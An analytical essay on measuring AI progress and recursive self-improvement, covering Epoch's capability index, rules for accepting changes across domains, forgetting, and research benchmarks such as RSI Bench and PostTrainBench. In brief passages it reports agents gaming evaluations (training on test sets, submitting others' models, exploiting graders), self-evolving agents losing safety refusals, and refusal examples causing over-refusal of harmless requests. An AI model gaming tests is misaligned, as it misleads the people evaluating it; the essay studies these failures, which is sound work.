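Even a perfect correlation across today's models would not show that their abilities must rise together. Among children, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words does not make the child taller. Similarly, newer AI models are usually built with more computing power, more data and more refined training, and their developers have worked on all the popular benchmarks. The correlation reflects all these changes together, while an improvement loop usually changes one thing at a time.

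Epoch's article on Claudiness contrasts two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be developed separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. AI history contains examples of each. Training on ordinary web text once improved language models on many tasks that had needed specialised systems, whereas AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else.

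Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests testing whether an unusual ability correlates with the general factor, using a benchmark that has not leaked into training data. However, outsiders do not know what the models have seen in training, so they cannot be sure which abilities are unusual.

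The distinction matters most for changes to an agent's harness. An edit that helps the agent run tests could raise its coding score without affecting its knowledge of chemistry. Even between two coding benchmarks, where transfer should be relatively easy, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains carried over well in one direction and poorly in the other.

An index can hide this unevenness by making a large improvement in one domain look like a small improvement in all of them. Suppose an agent scores 50% on five benchmarks in different domains, each with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150. A new harness raises its coding score to 73% and leaves the others unchanged. If the developer runs only the coding benchmark, the formula gives a gain of 10 index points. With all five benchmarks in the fit, the gain is about 2 points, and the expected score is 55% on every benchmark, although the agent actually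 scores 73% on coding and 50% on the other four.

Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on the index even if they are very capable in their own domain. A system that was good only at designing better training methods might get a mediocre score and still matter a great deal for recursive self-improvement.

### Are equal steps on the scale really equal?

Claims about the pace of progress need an interval scale, on which one extra unit always means the same amount, rather than just a ranking. In degrees Celsius, for example, the difference between 10° and 20° is the same as between 20° and 30°. Epoch AI describes the index as linear in this sense, so a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

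Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. A test score is a proxy for the ability tested, which is itself a proxy for what people care about. Rough proxies are good enough for a ranking, since a student who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but they can't show that the first student is 50% better.

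In the index, the intervals come from the assumed S-shaped curve. A little algebra shows how much freedom this leaves. Define G = 2^(C/5) for each model and H = 2^(D/5) for each benchmark, so that G doubles with every five index points. The formula for the expected score becomes

score = G^k / (G^k + H^k), where k = 5α / ln 2

This predicts exactly the same scores as the original, so no benchmark result could show which one describes progress correctly. Suppose the best model gains 10 index points a year for two years. Progress is steady when measured by C, but capability quadruples each year when measured by G, and the second year's gain is four times the first year's.

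Five points is a useful unit because, when Epoch launched the index, a gain of about that size corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. Much the same progress therefore appears as exponential growth on a chart of time horizons and as a roughly straight line on a chart of the index.

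Lewis also shows that neither unit matches ordinary ideas of ability very well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If equal numbers of minutes meant equal steps in ability, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. An early version of the index put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive.

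Lewis expects most reasonable curves to give a similar broad trend, and Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted the data about as well as the S-curve. He worries more about the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve, differing only in its position and steepness. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles and science questions should both follow it. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, and the distances between them could be almost anything.

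This could affect the finding that the index began to rise faster in mid-2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time, and Lewis calculated that the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards were about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older ones. The general ability that the index measures may therefore have shifted towards what the new models did best. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if progress had really accelerated and the benchmarks had merely become more discriminating.

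A reader replied under Lewis's essay that temperature has a similar problem. Different thermometers give scales that agree only at the points where someone has calibrated them to match, and one could argue for a logarithmic scale over the usual one. Scientists settled on a scale by building models that predict useful outcomes and checking whether they worked. Researchers could justify the units of a capability index in the same way, for instance by using it to predict how models will do on benchmarks that do not exist yet. Lewis discusses the same history but notes that thermometers had fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and that AI has very few.

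The index's units have a fixed meaning within its statistical model. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a ten-point gain always multiplies an AI system's odds of success by about 2.7, whether the system starts at 100 or 150. It is therefore meaningful to say that the index rose twice as fast this year, as a claim about benchmark results, but the index alone cannot support the claim that AI progress doubled.

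Much of a self-improvement loop can work without equal intervals on the scale. Deciding whether to promote a candidate requires only that the better version ranks higher. Some comparisons of speed don't require equal intervals either. If one team takes twelve months to bring a system from 150 to 160 and another takes six, the faster team needed half the time on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. The objection that intervals may be unequal applies most to claims that a single series of systems is accelerating, because each new gain covers a different part of the scale.

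### Does the index predict useful work?

If one number captured general ability, two models with the same index would do about equally well on new kinds of work. Epoch has tested this on tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Their test uses the standards Epoch would apply to a human employee. In the October round, which had 11 tasks and six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65% each.

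In November, Epoch tested the successors of both models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were roughly tied on the index. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that gap would correspond to about 9 index points. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task.

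Both developers' models rose by several points on the index between October and November. Anthropic's new model also did much better than its predecessor on Epoch's work, while OpenAI's scored the same as its predecessor. If the tasks and grading stayed comparable across the two rounds, a similar rise in the index came with a large practical gain for one developer's model and none for the other's.

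This evidence is too limited to show that the index is useless. Eleven tasks from a single research institute are a small sample, people graded the work by hand, and another employer's tasks might have favoured OpenAI's model. But Hong describes some weaknesses that few benchmarks test. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. An improvement loop guided by benchmark scores would be unlikely to correct these habits.

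The benchmarks in an index can also be flawed. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had reviewed a further set of benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and could not reach a verdict on four others because they provided too little information. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of a flaw in any one, but it does not remove flaws they share, such as leaked answers that raise a model's scores on several tests.

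Most benchmarks also count how often a model succeeds on a single try, which can hide unreliable performance. A small change in that score can therefore matter more than it appears to. If a model's errors were independent and equally likely on every question, raising its chance of success per try from 97% to 99% would raise its chance of succeeding five times in a row from 86% to 95%. An agent that has to complete a hundred such steps without a mistake would go from a 5% chance of success to 37%. On a nearly saturated benchmark, the same improvement would add two points to the score, and a self-improvement loop with a few hundred test tasks might well treat it as noise.

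## How should a change be judged when it helps in some domains and not in others?

An average can rise while important abilities decline, because gains in some areas can outweigh losses in others. This happens even within a single benchmark. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four published methods to improve two agent harnesses on banking and computer terminal tasks, and ran every agent eight times on each task. One of the 16 resulting agents raised its success rate on 97 banking tasks from 27.4% to 32.6%. It solved 13 tasks that the original agent had never solved, but failed all eight attempts on 10 that the original had solved at least once.

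All 16 agents gained some tasks and lost others. Some of these changes are due to chance. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so two runs of an unchanged agent would differ. But when Wang and colleagues read the logs of tasks with large changes, they also found differences in behaviour, such as agents that stopped too early or passed wrong arguments to a tool.

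### What each decision rule assumes

Let d_j be the change in true performance in domain j. A developer could accept a change under any of these rules:

- Weighted average: w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … > 0
- No domain may get worse: d_j ≥ 0 in every domain, and above 0 in at least one
- Non-inferiority: d > 0 in the target domain, and d_j > −m_j in every other domain

The weights in an average determine how much a gain in one domain offsets a loss in another. With equal weights, the average still rises if coding improves by 10 points and refusal of dangerous requests falls by 9. The choice of benchmarks can also weight domains without anyone noticing, since a suite with four coding benchmarks and one safety benchmark counts coding four times. A capability index has the same problem.

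If no domain may get worse, a tiny loss in one domain rules out a change, however large the gains elsewhere. This rule favours the current version, whose mix of strengths may be an accident of how people built it. The result also depends on how evaluators divide the domains. If they split coding into ten languages, a loss in any one of them rules out the change, even if coding improves overall.

Non-inferiority comes from drug trials, where a gentler treatment may be acceptable if it is not much worse than the standard one. The margin m_j is the loss the developer will tolerate in domain j, and it can be much smaller for safety than for trivia. Tolerated losses can add up. Ten promotions that each lower a domain's score by 2 points leave it 20 points lower, even though each loss was within a 3-point margin. Comparing each candidate with a fixed early version, as well as with the current one,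 would reveal the accumulated loss.

### A harmless change in 20 domains

These rules refer to true performance, which the developer has to estimate. Suppose a system solves 70% of tasks in each of 20 domains, and a candidate contains a change that does nothing. Each version runs on its own 200 random tasks per domain. One score then has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and the difference between two scores has one of 4.6. In any given domain, the chance of a measured drop of more than 5 points is about 14%. If the domains are independent, the chance of at least one such drop is

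1 − (1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.95

A rule that rejects any drop above 5 points in a domain therefore rejects this harmless change about 95% of the time. If the rule rejected any measured drop, the change would pass about twice in a million tries. The average over all 20 domains has a standard deviation of only about 1 point, which helps explain why developers like averages.

Running both versions on the same tasks reduces noise if task difficulty determines most results. If two runs disagree on 10% of tasks, the standard deviation of the difference in their scores falls to 2.2 points. If each run instead had an independent 70% chance of success on every task, the runs would disagree on 42% of tasks and pairing would not reduce the standard deviation. The table shows roughly how often different rules reject the harmless change, assuming 10% disagreement on shared tasks.

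| Reject the change if… | 200 separate tasks per domain | 200 shared tasks | 1,000 shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| any measured drop exceeds 5 points | 95% | 20% | under 0.1% |
| any drop is significant at the 5% level | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| any drop is significant after a Bonferroni correction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| the data fail to show that every loss is under 5 points | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1% |

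The Bonferroni correction tests each domain at 0.25% instead of 5%. This prevents most false alarms but makes the rule likely to miss real losses. With 200 separate tasks, a measured drop must reach about 13 points to count, so a change that truly lowered performance in one domain by 10 points would pass about three times in four. A result of "no significant loss" may only mean that the test had too few tasks to detect one.

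The last row is a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any loss is small. It needs no correction for the number of domains, because the change must pass in every domain, and a domain that has really lost 5 points has at most a 5% chance of passing. For the harmless change to pass nine times in ten, the developer needs about 700 shared tasks per domain with a 5-point margin, and about 18,000 with a 1-point margin.

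Strict rules also reject good candidates in practice. Wang and colleagues replayed past decisions under a rule that required a higher mean score and capped the mean regression at 5 points. The rule kept the candidate that later proved best in only 6 of 16 pools. The methods' own rules kept it in 15, but they also kept more candidates in total. Wang and colleagues' own method uses regressions only to break ties when it picks a version to modify. It lost fewer previously solved tasks than the method it was built on in three of four settings, and the same number in the fourth. It also changed other parts of the loop, so the tie-break may not explain the difference.

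### Do gains carry over?

Mixed results would matter less if most improvements helped in every domain. Gains usually carry over to new tasks of the same kind. *HarnessBank* (2026) reports significant gains on held-out tasks from six benchmarks, and on five of them the gain was at least 86% of the gain seen in training.

Harness changes also tend to work with other language models. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model inside the best SWE-bench agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Compared with the original harness, the evolved one raised the share of 200 tasks solved from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. In another test, an agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other programming languages as one evolved on all of them. One would expect this, because a more precise file editor is useful to almost any model in almost any language.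 The gains can be much smaller when the starting point is strong. In *SelfSearch* (2026), evolved agents beat the initial one by 1.6 to 4.2 points when a different model ran them.

Transfer between domains is less consistent. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents could also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes (the improver). They evolved agents on reviewing papers and designing reward functions for robots, then transferred them to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred agents scored 0.0 at first, so their skill at the old tasks did not directly help. But after 50 rounds, the transferred improver produced graders with a median accuracy of 0.63, while the original improver's median was still 0.0. Nearly all the benefit came from the improver rather than from the task-solving code transferred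 with it.

The contrast overstates the difference in ability. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from fixing that. When Zhang and colleagues let both kinds of hyperagent keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the transferred ones reached 0.64 and the fresh ones 0.61, which is not a significant difference. The transferred experience seems to have given the hyperagents a faster start, with little sign of a better final result.

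Training on a mixture of domains might produce broader gains. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) had a model rewrite its own 49-line harness using tasks from five benchmarks, then tested the result on five others. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score on the unseen benchmarks rose by 12.5 points. Most of that gain came from fixing one fault on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The original harness had crashed on 65 of the benchmark's tasks because long command outputs overflowed the model's input limit, and the new harness shortened them. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

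Other results depend on which edits the agent carries over. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports tests of transfer between two secure-programming benchmarks. A rival method scored below the unimproved baseline on whichever benchmark it had not trained on, falling from 42.9% to 39.3% on one and from 46.7% to 36.7% on the other. Harmony Harness separates general edits from benchmark-specific ones and transfers only the general ones, and its scores rose to 57.1% and 70.0%. These percentages suggest test sets of about 28 and 30 tasks, so the rival's losses may amount to only one task and three tasks, but Harmony Harness's gains are harder to attribute to chance.

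*GDPevo* (2026) tested whether practice in one area of business helps in another. Skills learned from worked examples lowered the score in five of six transfers, by up to 5 points. When agents instead reflected on their own attempts, practice with customer-relations tasks raised finance scores by 5.9 points, more than the 2.6 it added to customer relations. These results are at most suggestive, because each area had only five practice tasks and five test tasks. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) used larger test sets, with 56 to 86 tasks in each of four domains, and similarly found that no automatic method it tested produced transfer gains consistently.

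### What improvement can cost

A single edit can remove an ability the system already had. In the second stage of Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol adapted its harness to a new benchmark, Claw-Eval, and gained 10.4 points on tasks with images, but its score on GAIA2, one of the original benchmarks, fell from 47 to 38. The last update had added a rule that made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible to complete. Xu had mixed 20 previously solved tasks into each round as a safeguard, but none in that round belonged to this category.

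Weaker models did more damage. GPT-5.6 Luna's harness deleted old messages to save space, including users' requests, which made runs longer. The model mistook the extra length for pointless repetition and deleted even more, and its average score ended 9.2 points below where it started. Xu's loop checked only that the code ran before accepting a change, so even a crude comparison of scores might have stopped the decline.

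Changing a model's weights can cause forgetting, which averages also hide. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before further training and wrongly after it. On multiple-choice tests with k options, they subtracted the flips expected from lucky guesses:

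chance flips = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four answer options and 70% accuracy both times, the correction is 3% of questions, which is probably too small. If the model guesses afresh on the same 40% of questions each time, 0.4 × ¼ × ¾ = 7.5% of all questions will flip from right to wrong. After subtracting the 3%, an unchanged model would still appear to have forgotten the answers to 4.5% of questions.

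Losses were mostly low to moderate across almost 30 combinations of models and training, which was better than earlier research on forgetting had led people to expect. Training on reasoning tended to improve performance in mathematics and logic a lot, and the largest losses were on questions about culture.

The training method may also affect how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and that the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. Measuring this divergence could therefore warn of forgetting without tests in the old domains. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning in a 3-billion-parameter model, though the model learned the new task more slowly that way. But Harmon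 and colleagues saw similar forgetting with both methods in widely used models, so the advantage may depend on the set-up.

An AI system can become less safe even if nobody trains it to be. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. When these strategies were added to its prompt, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Some of the drop in refusals might come from having any long, task-focused text in the prompt, regardless of what the agent had learned. Shao and colleagues also found that models became less safe after training on data they had generated.

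*SEABench* (2026) compared self-improving agents with unimproved copies in scenarios designed to provoke failures. Task completion rose in all but one combination of model and editable component, but safety failures also rose, from 833 to 1,105 in 3,435 attempts each (24% to 32%). In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), giving agents examples of refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but also made them refuse harmless requests.

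### Can one system guard several properties?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, try to protect other properties while quality rises. Their system asks a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to revise its answers for up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. It watches a Goal Drift Index, which compares the current answer with the first one:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical drift

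Semantic drift is the distance between numerical representations (embeddings) of the two answers, and distributional drift is the difference between collections of embeddings. Structural drift is change in features such as length and layout, and lexical drift is change in word frequencies. The process stops if the index passes 0.44. SAHOO also checks explicit constraints, such as valid code and no fabricated facts, and estimates the risk that quality will fall from its earlier peak.

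These measures are not independent enough to protect several properties. All four parts of the index measure how much the text has changed, and two of them use the same embeddings. Deleting one "not" could make a true answer false and barely change any of them, while a thorough correction of a wrong answer could raise all four. The regression estimate uses only the history of the quality score, so it would miss any harm that the score misses. The constraints come closest to an independent check, but somebody has to specify them, and the system recorded 170 truthfulness violations, 91 of them fabrications.

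The experiment also does not show that the safeguards helped, because Sahoo and colleagues ran no version without them. Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%. It reports a ratio of quality gain to drift of 0.60 for truthfulness, although dividing the average gain by the average drift gives about 0.07.

A more convincing design would give each property its own tests and grader. *Harmony Harness* does this on a small scale with a benchmark that uses functional tests to check whether a program works and a separate check for security. A developer could then set a separate margin for each property, so an improvement in one could not hide damage to the other.

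### The pull towards what is easy to check

In the SAHOO experiment, quality rose by 12.3 points in coding and 11.6 in mathematics, but only 2.6 in truthfulness, from similar starting scores. The three scales differ, so these gains are weak evidence about how hard each ability is to improve. But a rule for deciding which changes to adopt can favour easily checked domains even if all domains are equally easy to improve.

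Suppose a developer has 2,000 coding tasks with automatic tests and 50 writing tasks that people must grade. If two versions disagree on 20% of tasks, an ordinary 5% test will detect a coding gain of 2.5 points four times in five, but a writing gain would have to be about 16 points to be detected as often. The loop will therefore accept many small improvements in coding and miss most improvements in writing. If only a significant drop can block a change, it will also miss most losses in writing. A non-inferiority rule instead requires evidence that no domain has become worse by more than a set margin. With too little writing data, that rule blocks every change, including those that improve coding, until somebody pays for more grading.

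Self-improvement can make some progress where no objective check exists if people have already supplied judgements to learn from. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, agents learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. Accuracy on held-out papers rose from 0.0 to 0.71, but the initial zero reflected answers in the wrong format. An existing hand-built reviewer is a fairer baseline. It scored 0.63, which is within the evolved agents' confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.75. The task measured agreement with past decisions, so an agent could do well on it without writing a useful review.

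## How is the ability of AI to improve AI tested?

An AI system can improve in many domains without getting better at building AI. A model that has become better at essays and chemistry problems may still be unable to diagnose a failed training run. Developers therefore test research skill directly, by giving an agent a real AI research task and checking whether the model, program or method it produces is better than the one it started with.

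Two early tests compared agents with people. According to *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), MLE-bench gave agents 75 machine learning competitions from Kaggle and used the leaderboards to compare them with human entrants. RE-Bench, cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), compared agents with human experts on AI research and development. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) object that competitions like Kaggle's reward preparing data well and combining models, so a winning entry contributes nothing to the next training run.

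### How RSI Bench works

The newest test is RSI Bench, which the AI data company Scale AI released on 2 December 2026. According to *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), about 60 AI researchers contributed 45 tasks in 10 areas of research. The areas range from choosing training data and designing model architectures to running models more efficiently and building better evaluators.

The agent receives instructions, code, data, models, a working baseline and a validation script. It has up to 12 H100-hours, where one H100-hour is an hour on a single Nvidia H100, a processor widely used to train AI. It can experiment and run the validation script as often as it likes to guide its development work. When it stops or runs out of time, it submits its method, instructions for reproducing it and a written summary. Scale copies only the submission into a clean environment and scores it on a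 hidden test to check the validation result.

The score is the share of the gap closed between the baseline and the best possible result:

gap closed = (submission − baseline) / (best possible − baseline)

On one task, the baseline solves 11% of problems, and the best possible score is 100%. An agent that scores 74% has closed (74 − 11)/(100 − 11) = 63/89, or 71%, of the gap between the two.

A submission that is worse than the baseline gets a negative score, down to −100%, while an invalid one gets zero. On tasks with a strong baseline, even a small drop in performance can lead to a very low score. If the baseline solves 90% of problems and an agent's version solves 80%, the agent scores −100%, which cancels out a perfect score on another attempt. The average therefore depends on how well an agent avoids submitting harmful changes as well as on how much it can improve on the baseline.

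Each of 13 leading models made three attempts at every task. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap, Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%, and three other models closed about 25% to 26%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of data. The agents made more progress on infrastructure and on post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Yi and Gosai attribute many failures to the agents' behaviour, such as stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and taking shortcuts.

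### Which tasks get in?

Researchers proposed hundreds of tasks. Each one has to pass eight checks before it enters the benchmark:

1. Reviewers check that the task leaves room for improvement, has a realistic budget and states what must carry over from validation to the hidden test.
2. Twenty-six automated checks examine the format, and a model reviews the task against 43 criteria, 25 of which can block it.
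3. A submission that changes nothing must come back as invalid.
4. Scale reruns the baseline to measure its average score and its spread on the hidden test.
5. Agents try to break the grader instead of solving the task, and any exploit that works counts as a defect to fix.
6. Four leading agents attempt the task three times each under its real budget.
7. A model reads the log of every trial for rule-breaking before the score counts.
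8. Two Scale researchers confirm that the task is well specified, remains hard for leading models and separates weaker models from stronger ones.

These checks address several of the problems that undermine improvement loops. The fourth measures how much the baseline's score can vary by chance, and the fifth is meant to detect reward hacking before it can affect the results. The last check also lowers the scores, because it excludes tasks that the best models already do well. GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored higher than 29.7% if Scale had kept those tasks, so the score is not the share of AI research that the model can do.

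### When the best possible score is out of reach

Yi and Gosai note that a task's theoretical best is not always achievable. For example, researchers usually measure pre-training by loss, which is zero only if a model predicts every next word with complete certainty. No model could do that, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. Suppose a baseline has a loss of 3.0 and no possible model could get below 2.0. An agent that lowers the loss to 2.7 closes 10% of the gap to zero, but 30% of the gap to the best achievable result. Measuring against the theoretical best could therefore explain some of the poor performance on pre-training, depending on how many of those tasks use loss as their measure.

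The size of a measured improvement also depends on the units. One task in AI4AI-Bench involves pruning, which removes some of a language model's weights to make it smaller. The test measures the damage by perplexity, which is 1 for a perfect predictor and higher for a worse one. Perplexity was 53.4 after pruning with the original method and 16.2 with one agent's version, which closes 71% of the gap to 1. Measured by loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, the same improvement is a drop from 3.98 to 2.79, which closes only 30% of the gap to zero. Chi and colleagues use the logarithm because it puts the task on the same scale as other tasks that measure likelihood.

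Some tests use human work as the reference instead. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, ask agents to invent better methods for 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. On measures with a theoretical limit, the score is

score = 100 × [ (result − worst) / (limit − worst) ]^γ

"Worst" is the weakest human-designed method's result in the comparison, and γ is set so that the strongest one scores 50. For example, if the weakest method is 60% accurate and the strongest is 90% accurate, γ is about 2.4, and an agent that reaches 95% accuracy scores 72.

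The strongest human method for each task scored 42.6 on average, which is below 50 because different methods won on different measures. The best agent in the full test scored 36.0. It was based on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Even so, its score was much closer to that of the strongest human methods than to a perfect score.

The contrast is sharper for Claude Opus 5.5, which closed only about a quarter of the gap on RSI Bench but matched or beat systems built by people on all six tasks in *Singularity-Bench* (2026). The two results cannot be compared directly because the tasks differ, but they are compatible, since an agent can outperform good human work and still be far from a theoretical optimum that no person has come near.

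### How good was the starting point?

A large share of the gap may be easy to close if the baseline is weak. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave agents 10 hours on one H100 to train a small base model for one benchmark. The test covered four base models and seven benchmarks. The best agent, again based on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%.

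The average gives each benchmark a weight of 1 divided by the gap between the base and official scores. With these weights, the overall share of the gap closed equals the simple average of the seven separate shares:

(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 36%

But the base models scored 18.1% without any training when their prompts included a few worked examples, which closes 24% of the gap. The base models often failed to follow the required format, and one scored 8.5% on multiple-choice science questions where guessing would give 25%. Much of the agents' improvement may therefore have come from teaching models to answer in the required format rather than to solve harder problems.

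Agents did beat the official versions in a few cases. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google had trained its version for many uses, while the agent trained for only one. Some agents also cheated by training on the test set or submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained. A model judge checks for such cheating, and any run it flags gets the base model's score.

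*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can improve another agent's harness. The model sees detailed results on development tasks and only total scores on validation tasks, with a limited number of evaluations on each. A hidden test then measures the share of the gap closed. For each task, the table compares the best average result among 15 combinations of model and coding tool with the best result among five existing harnesses run unchanged.

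| Task | Best AI-improved harness | Best existing harness |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 67% | 60% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | 55% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 28% | 48% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 45% | 51% |

On two of the four tasks, installing an existing harness would have worked better than having any of the models improve the supplied one. The starting harnesses were deliberately simple, and the one for GAIA did not work. Ursekar and colleagues found that the models improved weak harnesses far more than strong ones. This is a serious limitation for recursive self-improvement, because a system that keeps improving its harness will soon be working on a strong one.

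### Tuning and invention

An agent can improve its score by finding a new method or just by tuning an old one. Chi and colleagues designed AI4AI-Bench to distinguish the two. They argue that better training algorithms matter most for recursive self-improvement because every later training run can use them. An agent gets four hours on one Nvidia B300 processor to rewrite the training code in one of ten research projects. The evaluators then run the rewritten code from scratch for up to 12 hours and measure the result with a test that the agent could not use. The original algorithm scores 0.1 and the theoretical optimum scores 1.

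The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original algorithm to the optimum. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, either because the code did worse than the original or because it produced no usable model. Another language model classified the changes in 263 submissions. In 141, the agent had changed only settings of the run, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example by altering the loss it optimised or the data it used. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141 that changed only settings. Stronger systems were more likely to attempt changes to how the model learned, so the difference does not show how much the changes themselves helped.

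Agents seem to attempt more ambitious changes when they reason more. The share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Some successful submissions redefined the task. The original pruning method removes weights in a single pass, but one agent added a round of further training, which lowered the perplexity to about 13. This is useful, but some of the gain came from the extra training and not from a better way to choose which weights to remove.

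Lyu and colleagues restrict such shortcuts by letting agents edit only the component under study and by limiting the model's size. When they removed the size limit, some agents beat the best human methods just by making the model larger.

### What an average conceals

An average over different tasks can depend heavily on one of them. In AI4AI-Bench, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.278 at high reasoning effort and 0.190 at the next level up. Nearly all of the difference came from one task, in which a model learns to solve puzzles. At high effort, the agent replaced trial-and-error learning with imitation of correct solutions and got a perfect score. Without that task, the averages are 0.197 and 0.195.

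Rankings also change from task to task. In *RSIGym* (2026), agents improved the same model in 29 of 30 combinations of agent and benchmark. The agent that came last overall did best on one of the five benchmarks. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), where agents choose training data, three different agents won the three software engineering tasks. A developer who needs help with one part of AI research should look at the results for that part.

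OpenAI's internal RSI Index tests models on debugging research systems, optimising low-level code and training recipes, running experiments and improving another model. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a score of 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not published the tasks or their weights. It does list scores on four related evaluations, but Sol's simple average on those is 47.3%, so the index must use other tasks, unequal weights or a different scale. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra beat Sol on two of the four but scored lower on the index, at 56.3%. The 16-point rise is evidence of progress on the tasks OpenAI chose, but nobody outside the company can judge how much it matters for research.

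### Can a short test stand in for months of research?

Most of these tests last hours, whereas research projects can take months. Rank and colleagues note that official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours, compared with ten in their test. A small budget can understate an agent's ability, since a good idea may need more computing power before it improves results. It can also overstate it, because some methods work in small models and fail in large ones. To reduce this second risk, Lyu and colleagues shrink an experiment only if known methods keep their published ranking at the smaller size. This makes the small test more credible, but a new method could still behave differently when scaled up.

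Short tasks also leave out much of a researcher's judgement, because someone has already chosen the problem, built the baseline and decided how to measure success. Lyu and colleagues tested part of this judgement by letting agents divide a fixed computing budget among experiments of different sizes. Performance generally fell, and only one of five models improved. This suggests that skill at well-defined tasks may not carry over to planning a research programme, although the models date from early 2026 and newer ones may plan better.

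### Does it follow that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet"?

Yi and Gosai conclude from their results that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". They hypothesize that it would at least require an agent to be proficient at tasks like these, which is plausible, but they do not say what score would count as proficient. Their announcement also gives no results for human researchers with the same budget. A score of 29.7% would be poor if experts closed 90% of the gap in 12 H100-hours, but impressive if they closed 20%.

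An improvement loop also does not have to approach a theoretical optimum, since modest gains might be enough if they compound. It does not need every skill on the benchmark either, since a system that was very poor at pre-training might still keep improving its own harness.

RSI Bench measures a skill that recursive self-improvement would probably need, but a high score would not demonstrate the process itself, because every attempt starts from the same baseline and nothing the agent produces goes back into the model being tested. Showing that an improver has become better at improving requires a different experiment, such as a swap test, which gives earlier and later improvers the same starting system and budget.

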